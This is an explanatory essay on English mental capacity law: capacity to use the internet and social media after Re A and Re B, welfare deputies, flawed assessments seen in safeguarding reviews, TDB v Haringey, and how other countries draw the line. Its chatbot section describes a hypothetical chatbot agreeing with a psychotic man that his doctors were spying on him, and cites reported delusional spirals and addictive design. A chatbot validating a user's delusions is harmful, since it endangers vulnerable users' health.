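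A was a 21-year-old gay man with a learning disability and impaired executive functioning. Concerns about his internet use began in 2016, when he was living with his parents, according to Stephensons' *Mental capacity and the use of the internet and social media*. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *B v A Local Authority* (2019) notes that he had shared intimate photographs. B was a 31-year-old woman with a learning disability and epilepsy. She wanted to live with Mr C, who had convictions for multiple sexual offences and messaged her continually.

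Cobb J declared that A lacked capacity to make decisions about using the internet and social media. He made only an interim declaration about B, because she might gain capacity with help.

### A separate decision

Cobb J treated going online as a separate decision from those about care or contact with other people. He thought that combining them might unnecessarily deprive disabled people of internet access, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A* (2019). For example, a man who cannot decide what help he needs with washing could lose the right to decide whether to join a football forum. He also thought that there was significant scope online for grooming, bullying and encouragement to self-harm, and that these dangers might be less apparent when people met in person.

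However, he treated using the internet and social media as a single decision. He thought it impractical to assess someone separately for chatting, entertainment, education and looking things up. This approach requires fewer assessments, but a person who cannot cope with messages from strangers may also lose the right to decide whether to watch films, even if whoever decides for them still lets them watch.

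### The six items

Cobb J listed six pieces of relevant information, which in plain words are:

1. Other people can pass on whatever you share, including to strangers, and you may not know about it or be able to stop it.
2. Some sites have privacy and location settings that limit who can see your information and pictures.
3. If you post or share something rude or offensive, you may upset people.
4. People you meet online may lie about who they are, and an online "friend" may not be friendly.
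5. Some of them may be dangerous. They may want to hurt you, or exploit you for money or sex.
6. If you look at or share extremely rude or offensive material, you may be committing a crime and get into trouble with the police.

The person must understand that privacy settings exist and be able to decide, with support, whether to use them, but doesn't need to know how they work. Cobb J chose the words "rude or offensive" because people with learning disabilities could easily understand them as covering both insults and sexual material. He said the sixth item was not meant to state the criminal law. He wanted people to know that they should avoid such material and not investigate it or send it on.

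The sixth item is still a poor guide to staying out of trouble. Plenty of very offensive material is legal, and a boyfriend who forwards a teenager's intimate selfie may be committing a crime even though the image may not look offensive to him. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's practice guide therefore tells staff to explain which material may be criminal, and suggests inviting a police officer to help.

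The guide also offers dozens of sample questions, such as whether it is all right to say something racist online as long as you are joking. It warns staff to identify the specific harm first and choose questions that fit it, because otherwise they may set the standard too high. A person could easily guess the answers to some of the questions, such as "Should you always accept friend requests on social media?" An assessor will learn more by talking about friend requests while using Facebook with the person, which the guide also suggests.

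### The risk that Cobb J left out

Cobb J considered whether the test should include the risk that internet use will harm the user psychologically. He accepted that internet use can be addictive, and that violent sites or extreme pornography could cause distress or distort someone's view of relationships. But he thought many users with capacity never consider this risk or are indifferent to it, so he left it out.

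This protects disabled people from having to meet a higher standard than everyone else. But many capable people ignore privacy settings too, and Cobb J kept those on the list. People can also understand a risk without caring about it, and capacity depends on whether they can understand it. A better reason for the exclusion is that psychological harm is vague. An assessor who disapproves of what someone watches could easily decide it is bad for them, then treat their disagreement as a failure to understand.

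Callum, a hypothetical 23-year-old with a learning disability, films buses and posts the videos on a public account. Most nights he stays up until 4 a.m. answering comments, and he has lost a job at a garden centre because he kept oversleeping. An assessor explains each point and then asks him about it.

| What Callum has to understand | His answer |
|---|---|
| Others can pass on what he shares | "Someone put my night bus video on their page. I can't get it back." |
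| Privacy settings exist | "You can do it so it's just friends. My sister helps me." |
| Posts can upset people | "I said a driver was fat and he saw it. I took it down." |
| People may lie about who they are | "He says he works at the depot. He might not." |
| Some people are dangerous | "They could be after my money, or hurt me. I don't meet them without Mum." |
| Some material may be criminal | "If it's really bad you shut it and don't send it on. That's police." |
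| Added item: being online may harm him | "It doesn't. I'm tired because of my mattress." |

On Cobb J's list, Callum has capacity. Suppose the assessor adds the seventh item, and Callum still blames the mattress after his sister has gone through a diary of his late nights with him. If he can't see the connection because of his disability, he now lacks capacity, and other people can decide about everything he does online. A shorter list could help someone who fails Cobb J's. If Callum believed that everything on the internet must be legal, he would fail on the sixth item, but he might pass if the assessor left that item out because he only looks at buses online. 39 Essex Chambers commented that defining the decision and choosing the information "can make a radical difference" to whether the law respects a person's choices.

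The assessor could do better by asking whether Callum can decide to keep his phone in his bedroom overnight. Lost sleep is clearly a consequence of that decision, and if he cannot take it into account, he loses control only over where his phone is kept at night. This decision is narrower than the one Cobb J defined, but it fits the practice guide's advice to start from the specific harm.

### Could B choose a home but not a visitor?

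Mental Health Law Online's *Re B* lists the seven separate questions Cobb J answered about B's capacity. He found that she could not decide about her care, because she could not say what kind of support she needed or how much. He also found that she could not decide about contact with other people, because she did not understand Mr C's convictions or know how to tell good people from bad ones online.

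Yet Cobb J found that she could decide where to live, and one of her options was Mr C's home. She could therefore legally choose to move in with him, even though she lacked capacity to decide whether to meet him. Cobb J admitted that judging each decision separately was somewhat artificial, but said the law required it.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *B v A Local Authority* in June 2019. According to ICLR's *B v A Local Authority* (2019), it held that judges should not treat overlapping decisions as self-contained, and that the finding about where B could live could not be upheld. If B moved in with Mr C, he would affect her care and safety every day, so these effects were among the consequences she had to understand.

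This avoids the contradiction, but a person found unable to make one decision can now lose the right to make others. If everyone who misunderstood their care needs also lost the right to choose a home, the court would in effect be taking away several decisions at once. *Bristol City Council v CC*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a later case in which Mrs Justice Theis resisted this. NHS bodies argued that a decision about where to live could not sensibly be separated from an understanding of care. Theis saw the force of this argument, but only one home was on offer and CC could understand what living there involved, so the presumption of capacity stood.

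The appeal settled much less about social media. The Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who was representing B, objected to Cobb J's reasoning but did not dispute that B lacked capacity to use social media. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and 'silos'* explains that the Court of Appeal dismissed this part of the appeal because people can appeal only against a judge's order, not the reasoning behind it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the six items were the right ones. It said only that any such list is guidance, which assessors should lengthen, shorten or adapt to the facts.

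When discussing whether B understood condoms, the court also said that assessing capacity is "not a general knowledge test". The question is whether the person can understand the facts once somebody explains them. The same must be true of privacy settings, which many people have never opened.

Assessors may add to the list, so Cobb J's exclusion of psychological harm cannot be absolute. Assessors should probably add such harm only when there is good evidence that the person being assessed has already suffered it or is likely to. Callum's lost job would count as evidence, unlike a general worry that young men spend too long on their phones.

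### XY and his family's powers

In *XY, Re*, Hilder (2026) had to decide who could make these choices for XY, a 29-year-old man who lacked capacity. His diagnoses included autism, OCD and a mild or borderline learning disability, and he lived in his own home with 24-hour support. He had posted racist comments and sexualised content of himself, and given strangers his full name and address.

A psychologist assessed XY's capacity to decide on screen time in October 2019, eight months after *Re A*. He thought the hours XY spent on his device were putting his "physical and mental well-being at risk". A social worker gave the same reason in 2024. Both treated harm to the user as relevant, although Cobb J had left psychological harm off his list. By the hearing, everyone agreed that XY lacked capacity in the relevant respects, so Judge Hilder did not have to decide whether such harm was relevant.

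In 2022 the court had appointed XY's parents and two brothers as his welfare deputies, which allowed them to make certain personal decisions for him. Their powers covered day-to-day care, some medical treatment, complaints, and whether he should take part in "particular leisure or social activities". In May 2024 XY's mental health co-ordinator lifted all the restrictions on his devices without consulting anyone. His mother spent a long time pressing the authorities to bring in new ones. Her lawyers argued that using the internet was a leisure or social activity, so the deputies could decide about it. The lawyers also argued that deputies could make any welfare decision that the order or the Act did not exclude.

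Judge Hilder rejected both arguments. Welfare deputies have only the powers that the court gives them, and under the Act judges should keep these as limited as is reasonably practicable. Because Cobb J had made internet use a separate issue, a power over leisure did not include it. The family's original application had mentioned internet use in only half a sentence of a six-page statement and three lines of 15 pages of evidence about capacity.

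She also refused to add the power at that point. By November 2025 the family and the public bodies had agreed a plan to manage XY's internet use, and she thought it was more likely to work because they had made it together. She acknowledged that the mother's frustration at the delay was legitimate.

The ruling keeps relatives from acquiring control over someone's online life through a vague phrase about leisure. The delay is harder to defend, because XY remained exposed to serious risks while the professionals decided what to do. Another family could avoid the problem by asking for this power explicitly and giving reasons, although a judge might still prefer to make the decision personally.

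The mother's lawyers had also argued that once a deputy has the power to make a decision, and is willing and able to make it, the court cannot make it instead. Judge Hilder disagreed. The Act lets the court make a decision itself "or" appoint a deputy, and she saw nothing to suggest that doing one rules out the other. Her view does not bind other judges, because XY's deputies had no such power and the point made no difference to his case. But it fits the Act's preference for decisions by the court, and she said judges had always worked this way.

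### Chatbots and AI companions

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no English ruling or guidance on capacity to use an AI chatbot or a companion app, which simulates a friend or partner. Mental Capacity Law and Policy has three posts tagged "internet", the latest from July 2023, and none with AI in the title. Its practice guide of March 2026 covers Facebook, dating apps and online banking but not chatbots.

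Cobb J's decision covers using the internet for company, entertainment and information, so an assessor would probably start from his six items. Two of them apply to chatbots with little change. Users still need to know that settings may limit what happens to their information, and that some material is criminal, including material they ask a chatbot to make.

The main worry with a companion app is that a user may describe her medical history to it thinking the conversation is private, when the company that runs the app may store what she types. Onward sharing also matters, but the risk of causing offence hardly matters unless she sends what the app produces to somebody else.

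The items about strangers need rewriting for companion apps. On social media, a person has to understand that other users may lie about who they are, and that "Emma, 24" may be a man of 50. A person using a companion app has to understand that a program writes the messages, however affectionate they are. Its advice may be wrong, and the company may profit from keeping them talking, though nobody at the other end is planning to rob them.

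Cobb J excluded the most worrying risk, which is harm to the user's mental health. Smakman (2025), in *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, refers to repeated reports of such harm in serious forms, including delusional spirals, and to alarm about chatbots' addictive features. These reports do not show how common the harm is, and most chatbot users probably think about it as little as social media users do. It would be unfair to require every disabled person who wants to use a chatbot to understand this risk.

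Suppose a man with a history of psychosis has twice stopped taking his medication after long conversations in which a chatbot agreed that his doctors were spying on him. For him, another relapse is a reasonably foreseeable consequence, regardless of what other users consider. An assessor should include this risk in the relevant information, show him what happened the last two times, and find out whether he can take it into account. If he can, he may keep talking to the chatbot, even if his doctors think he is being foolish.

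## Why is the test so often applied badly?

These lists help only if someone carries out a proper assessment, and staff often don't. Some decide that a person lacks capacity because of a diagnosis, or because the person refuses what they recommend. Others write that the person has capacity, or has a right to make unwise decisions, and treat this as a reason to do nothing.

The House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 described both mistakes. It admired the Act but found that staff often ignored their duties under it, which it blamed on paternalism in health care and risk aversion in social care. It also found that staff sometimes used the presumption of capacity to justify poor care or a failure to step in, and that some seemed to do so deliberately, to avoid responsibility for a vulnerable person. The committee wanted an independent body to oversee the Act, but the government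 set up an advisory forum instead. More than a decade later, that forum, the National Mental Capacity Forum (2026), conceded that "we are still not where we want to be".

### Treating disagreement as incapacity

CT, the man with a head injury who alternated between hospital and the street, lost his first case partly because he did not accept what doctors said about his impairments. The mental health charity Mind joined his appeal and warned in *Landmark ruling gives patients back the power to challenge doctors' assessments* (2025) that, under the first ruling, people who disagreed with their psychiatrist could have lost the right to decide where to live or whom to see.

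Local Government Lawyer's *Senior Court of Protection judge approves adapted checklist for assessing capacity* reports that Mrs Justice Theis, when allowing the appeal, praised the high standard of one assessment and of the team manager's scrutiny of it. Some of the doctors' assessments were less structured, though she accepted that the circumstances at the time might explain this. She said that assessors should always state the date they saw the person. CT had nine assessments in nine months, and without dates a reader cannot tell whether two assessors disagreed or CT had changed.

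Independent experts can also overlook a foreseeable consequence of a decision. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a case about BW's capacity to decide about medication. Without the medication, BW was more likely to become aggressive again. BW had to understand where further incidents would probably lead, but the expert never explored this. Mrs Justice Lieven held that the presumption of capacity does not require a judge to give unusually strong reasons for departing from an expert's conclusion.

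### Capacity as a reason to do nothing

The opposite mistake is to assume that a person has capacity, relying on two of the Act's principles, the presumption of capacity and the unwise-decision rule. Neither principle is a reason to stop looking for evidence. A social worker who writes "unwise decision" in place of an assessment has not found out whether the person can make the decision.

An invented case shows how the test can be applied badly without anyone being lazy. In November a paramedic visits Mr Pryce, who is 61 and has an infected leg. Mr Pryce refuses to go to hospital but explains what might happen if he stays at home, so the paramedic reasonably records that he has capacity. In December a housing officer reads this note and offers to get his heating repaired. Mr Pryce says he will sort it out himself, and the officer writes "capacitous, declines support". In January a social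 worker reads both notes and closes the case, calling his situation a lifestyle choice.

Three services have recorded that Mr Pryce can decide for himself, but only the paramedic checked, and only about a single trip to hospital. Nobody has asked Mr Pryce whether he knows his heating has been off for two months, or why he has not called anyone. He may have good answers, but he may also have executive dysfunction, which a short conversation can easily miss.

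### What reviewers find after a death

In England, a local safeguarding board must hold a safeguarding adult review when an adult with care needs has died or suffered serious harm, somebody suspects abuse or neglect (including self-neglect), and there is concern about how services worked together. The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covered 652 reviews completed between April 2019 and March 2023. They concerned 861 people, 82% of whom had died. Self-neglect featured in 60% of the reviews, up from 45% in the first national analysis, which covered 231 reviews from the previous two years.

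Researchers studied 229 of the 652 reports in depth and found criticism of how staff had dealt with mental capacity in 58% of them, or about 133. Only poor handling of risk was more common, at 82%. The 58% includes both missing and inadequate assessments, so it doesn't show how many people had no assessment.

Some of the reports describe staff who had stopped being shocked. In one, practitioners had become desensitised to an adult's life in a "smelly, dirty and unsafe house" without water, electricity or heat, according to the Local Government Association. In another, staff described a person's risks so mildly that they never made clear the person could die without medication. Other staff assumed that people had chosen to live dangerously, and one review found a "culture of resignation" about a family's behaviour.

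An older analysis of 27 London reviews found similar problems. Community Care reported that 21 of the reviews mentioned mental capacity, and that many of the lessons concerned missing or poor assessments and a failure to question people's decisions respectfully. Four reviews recorded that staff had struggled to reach a confident or agreed conclusion.

These figures don't measure how often staff misapply the Act in ordinary cases, because boards hold reviews only when something has gone badly wrong. Reviewers also know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. But the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and care homes in England, has also reported over several years that understanding of the Act varies between services.

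The reviews are also much more likely to identify people wrongly judged to have capacity than people wrongly judged to lack it. A man who freezes at home after three services judge that he has capacity may become the subject of a review, but a woman whom staff wrongly keep in a care home probably won't. The reviews therefore don't show that staff respect people's choices too much overall.

Some reports praised staff who respected a refusal and still helped. In one case, a man who had fallen again refused to go to the emergency department. His community nurses explained the risks clearly, confirmed that he had capacity to refuse, and found him a bed in a community hospital instead. Elsewhere, a manager challenged a finding that someone could not decide where to live, because the assessment lacked detail.

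### *TDB v Haringey*

In 2026 the Court of Appeal considered whether a council could rely on the presumption of capacity instead of assessing capacity. The case concerned T, a man in his twenties with autism, ADHD and a personality disorder, who found some everyday tasks and social situations difficult and could be violent. In December 2024 the London Borough of Haringey assessed his needs under the Care Act 2014, which governs adult social care in England, but did not assess his capacity. The council decided that he could use mainstream services with help. T argued that this was unlawful.

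In August 2025 Judge Bird ruled for the council. He said T was entitled to the "important presumption of capacity" and that he had seen nothing to raise concern about T's capacity. Local Government Lawyer reports that the judge also thought mainstream care was in T's "best interests". He may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense, but under the Act, others decide in a person's best interests only if that person lacks capacity.

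T acted through a litigation friend on appeal (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary case listing, *TDB by his Litigation Friend NP (Appellant/Claimant) v London Borough of Haringey*, 2026). An adult normally needs a litigation friend only if he lacks the capacity to conduct the case himself. This casts doubt on the idea that there was no reason to check whether T could make decisions about his care, though it doesn't prove that he couldn't.

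The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), Lord Justice Baker held that whenever a council is assessing someone's care needs and there is reason to doubt the person's capacity, an appropriately qualified professional must assess their capacity before the council completes the needs assessment.

Baker found this duty in both the Care Act and the guidance. A council has to consider a person's well-being, which includes their control over daily life, and it cannot judge this properly without knowing which decisions the person can make. It must also help the person take part in the assessment, and may have to involve someone else if the person cannot ask for this. If an adult with capacity refuses a needs assessment, the council must generally respect the refusal, but it must still carry out the assessment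 if the adult is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect. If the adult lacks the capacity to refuse, the council must carry out the assessment when that is in the adult's best interests. So Mr Pryce's refusal alone would not have been enough for the council to close his case.

Mind also took part in this appeal and gave the court evidence about how councils were carrying out assessments. Baker called the deficiencies it described "concerning". He accepted that his ruling might give councils more work and some extra cost, but thought it would make assessments of people's needs more accurate. Mind had opposed a finding of incapacity in CT's case and wanted an assessment that might produce one in T's, but in both cases it was asking for a proper assessment.

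The ruling closes an obvious loophole but leaves a smaller one. The duty arises only when there is reason to doubt capacity, and a council that asks few questions will rarely find one. A nervous council might instead test every autistic person who asks for help, which would bring back the status approach at the start of the process. Good evidence for doubt would be something the person has said or done, such as agreeing to a plan and then being unable to explain any of it.

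### What causes the mistakes?

The national analysis also recorded the problems within organisations that reviewers had criticised. The last column of the table suggests how each might spoil a capacity assessment.

| Problem | Share of the 229 reviews | Possible effect on an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 31% | Nobody sends back a record that says only "has capacity" |
| Policies or procedures | 28% | Staff don't know what to do after a dangerous refusal |
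| Recording | 28% | The next visitor can't tell which decision the assessment covered |
| Staffing or workloads | 27% | Nobody has time to return when the person is more alert |
| Commissioning of services | 24% | Staff offer only a service that the person is sure to refuse |
| Training | 23% | Staff think the presumption forbids them to ask questions |

Services also failed to share information or coordinate their work in almost three-quarters of the reviews, according to the Local Government Association's *Briefing for senior leaders and SAB members*. In Mr Pryce's case, the paramedic, the housing officer and the social worker might have noticed the problem if they had talked to one another.

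These percentages show what reviewers chose to mention. Nobody compared the cases with similar ones that ended well, where staff may have been just as busy and poorly trained. Overwork is still a plausible cause, because a good assessment can take several visits and busy staff can instead write a one-sentence conclusion.

The influence of scarce services on capacity assessments is harder to detect, since no social worker will record a lack of services as her reason for finding someone capable. But councils have a clear financial incentive to find capacity. If a person has capacity and refuses help, the council can save money and describe the saving as respect for their autonomy.

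There is less direct evidence about fear of blame, which could influence staff in either direction. A nurse who fears an inquest may keep a patient in hospital. She may also write "has capacity" and let him go, because the decision is then recorded as his. One review suggested that staff may have accepted a woman's denials of ill-treatment out of a more immediate fear, because her daughter frightened them.

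### Which remedies work?

The 229 reports contained an average of nine recommendations each, about 2,000 in total, and 93% of the reports included recommendations to improve direct work with people. The Local Government Association complains that reviewers make little use of earlier reviews and research, and so keep relearning the same lessons.

Training is often proposed as a remedy, but there is little good evidence that it changes what staff do with real people. NICE called for research on this in its 2018 guidance on mental capacity. Theis approved a checklist for assessors in CT's case, which may well help, but no one seems to have measured whether assessments have improved since. The best experimental evidence is indirect. Researchers agreed much more often when they used a structured interview and knew the patient's history, but they had more time than most ward staff.

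A fair trial of a new assessment form would not be difficult to design. Some teams could use a form that asks for the exact decision, the facts staff explained and the person's own words, while other teams carried on as before. Experts who did not know which team had written each record could then judge whether the evidence in it supported its conclusion. This would show whether the form improved reasoning, but not whether fewer people came to harm.

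### Is the Act at fault?

The 2014 committee thought the Act was good but badly implemented. The case of the nurses who found their patient another bed supports this view, because they followed the Act as it stands without ignoring the man's refusal or abandoning him. Baker also said the legislation's meaning was clear.

The test may be unclear, since Judge Bird got it wrong. So did the first judge in CT's case, who had far more time and legal help than a social worker on a home visit. The Act presumes capacity in one short sentence but doesn't say when a doubt is serious enough to require an assessment or who should do it. For that, staff must turn to the Code of Practice, which is out of date.

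The Act's values can also mislead people who sincerely share them. The Local Government Association describes a service whose strong culture of choice and empowerment left staff less confident about challenging people and too little concerned with risk. More training in the Act's principles might have made that service worse, unless it also taught staff that they may ask a capable adult difficult questions.

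Most of the failures in the reviews come from how people used the Act, and a new statute would not give a social worker an hour to visit Mr Pryce. But the law also lacks an instruction about when to assess capacity, and that fault is easy to fix. *TDB* supplies the instruction for needs assessments under the Care Act, and the government could extend it to hospitals, housing and the police in the new Code it has promised.

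## How do other countries draw the line?

England could close the gap that *TDB* exposed without replacing its Act. Other countries have written quite different statutes. The main differences are whether the law requires a diagnosis or impairment, which abilities it tests, how others must decide for someone who lacks capacity, and whether patients can refuse psychiatric treatment on the same terms as surgery.

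The table compares the law in England and Wales with laws from seven other places: the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016, India's Mental Healthcare Act 2017, Norway's rules on compulsory psychiatric care as amended in 2017, California's Health Care Decisions Law, and Peru's Legislative Decree 1384 of 2018.

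| Place | Impairment required? | Abilities tested | How others must decide | Same rule for psychiatric treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Understand, retain, use or weigh, communicate | Best interests | No |
| Scotland | Yes, or a physical disability that prevents communication | Act; make, understand, remember and communicate decisions | Benefit to the person, with regard to their wishes | No, but compulsion requires significantly impaired decision-making |
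| Ireland | No | As in England | Will and preferences, as far as practicable | No |
| Northern Ireland | Yes | As in England, plus appreciate | Best interests | Yes, but not yet in force |
| India | Not in the test itself | Understand, appreciate consequences, communicate | Wishes, values and best interests together | The Act covers only mental healthcare |
| Norway | Yes | Understand what consent involves | The best overall solution for the patient | Mostly, with an exception for serious danger |
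| California | No | Understand the decision's nature and consequences, make it, communicate it | Known wishes, then best interest | For most drugs, but not for detention |
| Peru | No capacity test for disabled adults | None | Best interpretation of will and preferences | Consent is the rule, except in emergencies |

### Diagnoses and abilities

Irish law has no diagnostic requirement, which matters for people whose difficulties have no obvious medical cause. Decisis' *Orders granted for continuing care and restrictions for vulnerable adult lacking capacity* summarises the case of a 30-year-old woman who had grown up in a severely squalid home. All the clinicians agreed that she had no intellectual disability, but that trauma and learned behaviour had impaired her capacity. An English court would also have had to decide whether these effects counted as an impairment.

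However, the Irish judge had to rely on the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, because the 2015 Act did not sufficiently provide for depriving her of her liberty. The European Convention on Human Rights ties this kind of detention to a mental disorder, as in Mr Meyers's case, so a country that drops the diagnosis from its capacity test will probably still need one to detain someone this way. According to Stavert and McKay's *Unified mental health and capacity law*, Northern Ireland's legislators kept the link to an impairment for this reason.

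Small differences in wording could also change the result. Northern Ireland's test adds the word "appreciate", which seems to fit Mr Doyle, who understood heart disease but thought the tracings belonged to somebody else. The word may change little, though, because the UK Supreme Court has described the English and Northern Irish tests as materially the same. Scotland's list includes being incapable of "acting", which might make it easier to protect someone like Tom, who promises to inject his insulin and doesn't, but might also make it easier to treat an ordinary broken promise as incapacity.

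India's Act lists three abilities joined by "or". Read literally, this gives capacity to anyone who has just one of them, such as a patient who can shake his head but understands nothing. Parliament almost certainly did not intend this. India also has its own version of the unwise-decision rule for choices about mental healthcare.

### Heart surgery and psychiatric drugs

Suppose a woman with schizophrenia is detained in an English psychiatric hospital. She has capacity and refuses both a heart operation and antipsychotic drugs. The surgeon has to accept her refusal, even if she will die without the operation, but her psychiatrist can give her the drugs anyway.

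The difference arises because two bodies of law apply to her. General medical law depends on her capacity. Mental health law depends mainly on whether she has a mental disorder and whether there is a risk to her or to other people. Dawson and Szmukler (2006), in *Fusion of mental health and incapacity legislation*, explained that under such laws in Britain and Australasia, committed patients usually lose the right to refuse psychiatric treatment until they are discharged, whatever their capacity. (England has since made an exception for electroconvulsive therapy, which doctors generally cannot give to a patient who has capacity and refuses it.)

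Dawson, a lawyer, and Szmukler, a psychiatrist, proposed replacing both systems with a fusion law, a single statute based on capacity that would govern treatment without consent for both physical and mental illness. In an emergency, doctors and sometimes the police could intervene if they had reasonable grounds to believe someone lacked capacity. Specialists would then examine the person at set intervals. If the person still objected, a court or tribunal would decide whether treatment could continue and who should make decisions about it.

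Under this law, the woman could refuse the drugs as well as the operation. If she lacked capacity, doctors could give her either under the same safeguards. The proposal would therefore give some psychiatric patients more freedom, but it would also let doctors treat others sooner, without waiting for them to become dangerous.

The case for fusion rests on fairness. Dawson and Szmukler knew of no clear argument that mental illness impairs capacity in an essentially different way from physical illness. A patient made delirious by an infection may be just as unable to decide as one with psychosis. It is hard to see why the law should consider a patient's capacity when the treatment is surgery but not when it is a psychiatric drug.

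### Danger and relapse

Many people would object that some psychiatric patients are dangerous to others. Dawson and Szmukler would leave dangerous people who have capacity to the criminal law, as already happens with violent drinkers. People with mental illness commit only a small percentage of serious violence, according to the debate between Szmukler and Kelly (2016), *We should replace conventional mental health law with capacity-based law*. But the criminal law mostly acts after somebody has been hurt, and a relative who has received threats may not be reassured to hear that drinkers are more dangerous.

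Dawson and Szmukler accepted a limited exception. If a court had found someone unfit to stand trial, or not guilty by reason of insanity, doctors could treat that person even if they had capacity. This would require reliable evidence that the person had done something that amounted to a serious offence, that a serious mental disorder had contributed significantly to it, and that treatment could reduce the risk of it happening again. Convicted prisoners who regained capacity could refuse treatment and go back to prison. Dawson and Szmukler admitted that the proposal might therefore send more people with personality disorders to prison instead of hospital.

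*Harnessing the power of fusion?* criticises *A model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation*, a later version that Szmukler and Dawson wrote with Rowena Daw. *Harnessing the power of fusion?* finds unresolved tensions between treating people with mental disorders equally and treating them differently, and concludes that the rationale for fusion may be "irremediably flawed". That conclusion seems too strong because, although the exception for dangerous patients is discriminatory, it covers only people who have already done something serious, whereas ordinary mental health law can apply to people who have harmed nobody.

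Fluctuating capacity is a harder problem. Suppose Owen, who has a psychotic illness, loses capacity and doctors treat him without his consent. After three weeks on medication, he can decide for himself. He stops taking the drugs, relapses within two months and returns to hospital. This has happened four times. *Mental health and incapacity legislation*, a critical reply to the original proposal, cites a 1994 inquiry into a patient whom services had treated until he could make his own decisions and then left to fend for himself.

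Dawson and Szmukler suggested that the law could require someone like Owen to keep his capacity for a sustained period before doctors had to accept his refusal, or could let doctors continue treating him if his capacity was still "substantially diminished". Either rule might keep him well, but both allow doctors to override a man who can currently decide, which is what fusion was supposed to stop. The first rule also would not help a patient who is ill for the first time.

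It would be better to ask Owen, while he is well, what he wants doctors to do next time. This lets him bind himself without lowering the standard for everyone else. It won't help if he refuses to make a plan, and courts do not always uphold these plans. In July 2026 the Irish High Court ruled that a mentally ill woman's directive was invalid, where she had opposed psychiatric treatment even if her life was at risk (The Irish Times, *Mentally ill woman’s advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court*, 2026).

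### Has anyone tried it?

Northern Ireland passed a fusion law in 2016 but has brought only part of it into force. Stavert and McKay wrote in 2025 that the provisions on research, deprivation of liberty, and money and valuables were in operation. The rest was not, so the separate mental health law of 1986 still governed compulsory psychiatric treatment. The 1986 law would continue to apply to children under 16 even after the 2016 law was fully in force.

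Delays in bringing parts of Northern Ireland's Act into force have held up reform elsewhere. An independent review in 2018 said England and Wales should first find out how the Act had affected detention, suicide and the criminal courts, but nobody can measure the effects of provisions that aren't in force. The Mental Health Act 2025 reformed English psychiatric law without fusing it with capacity law. In Scotland, a 2022 review recommended making fusion a long-term goal and replacing capacity assessments with a broader test of autonomy that also considers pressure from other people. In November 2025, 39 Essex Chambers described reform of the Scottish incapacity Act as continuing, but very slowly.

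Norway offers better evidence, although it kept a separate mental health law. Since September 2017, doctors there have generally been unable to impose psychiatric care on a patient who has capacity, unless the patient's life, or another person's life or health, is in acute and serious danger. Using case registers, Høyer and colleagues (2022) found that after the change doctors made less use of community treatment orders, which require people living outside hospital to accept care. In interview studies by Wergeland and colleagues, patients who had come off these orders said they had more autonomy, while relatives said their own daily lives and responsibilities had scarcely changed.

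These findings suggest that a capacity condition can change what doctors do. They don't show that patients became healthier, and something else may have contributed to the fall in orders. The interviews also involved too few people to show how common the experiences were.

California separates detention from treatment. A hospital can briefly hold someone who has a mental disorder and is dangerous to themselves or others, or who cannot meet their basic needs. But outside an emergency, staff cannot give a detained patient antipsychotic drugs against their will until a hearing finds that the patient lacks the capacity to refuse them. This protects the public without assuming that a dangerous patient can't make decisions about medicine. It also means that a hospital may hold someone it is not allowed to treat.

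### Best interests, or will and preferences?

An English judge treats the wishes of someone who lacks capacity as only one part of their best interests. An Irish judge has to give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. The two judges may reach the same decision, as they probably would have about Mr B's foot. But the English judge was free to give Mr B's wishes less weight, while an Irish judge who didn't follow them would have to explain why it was not practicable to do so.

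The Irish Supreme Court first considered the 2015 Act in *CNB*, decided in October 2026. The case concerned a woman born in 1996, whom the court called Ava. She had schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. In 2022 the High Court had made her a ward of court, a status that treats a person as lacking capacity for everything. Ireland is phasing out wardship. It had planned to review every adult ward by 26 April 2026, but had to pass an amending Act because a significant number of cases would miss the deadline (Mondaq, 2026).

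When the High Court reached Ava's case, it ended her wardship and appointed a professional from an official panel to make decisions about her welfare and property. Her half-sister wanted to make the welfare decisions and appealed. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, the half-sister argued that Ava had wanted her father in the role, and that the solicitor acting in Ava's name had followed only the views of the official who managed Ava's affairs while she was a ward.

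Ms Justice Hyland held that Ava did not need a separate lawyer and, as a ward, could not instruct one. But the official had to make sure, as far as possible, that somebody found out what Ava wanted and told the court. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reproduces a summary in which Hyland added that a court must minimise its intervention in the person's life and consider the value of preserving family relationships.

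The half-sister also complained that the order was too broad. It gave the representative power over personal welfare and property without identifying particular decisions, and without any consideration of whether different people should make different ones. The Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles, and sent the application back for a new hearing. An order covering all of someone's welfare is hard to reconcile with a functional test, because nobody can have tested the person's ability to make every decision it covers. Judge Hilder had a similar concern in XY's case when she refused to read a power over leisure as a power over the internet.

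Will and preferences can also conflict with each other. Suppose Mrs Hale wrote five years ago that she would never live in a care home, but has since lost capacity, moved into one and come to enjoy it. The Irish Act requires a judge to respect both her past and her present wishes, but the judge can't follow both. To choose between them, the judge may have to ask which would be better for her, which is much the same question an English judge would ask.

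The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to functional tests themselves. It considers laws discriminatory if they use capacity assessments to take decisions away from disabled people, and it wants governments to replace those laws with support that lets people exercise their rights on the same basis as everyone else.

Peru has gone further towards this than most countries. Its 2018 decree recognised that disabled adults have full legal capacity and replaced guardianship for them with support. If Kieran lived there, a supporter could keep explaining to him what the loan to Lee involved, but could not forbid it merely because Kieran didn't understand. A judge can appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any will, even after serious efforts to communicate, and the supporter must follow the best interpretation of what that person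 would want.

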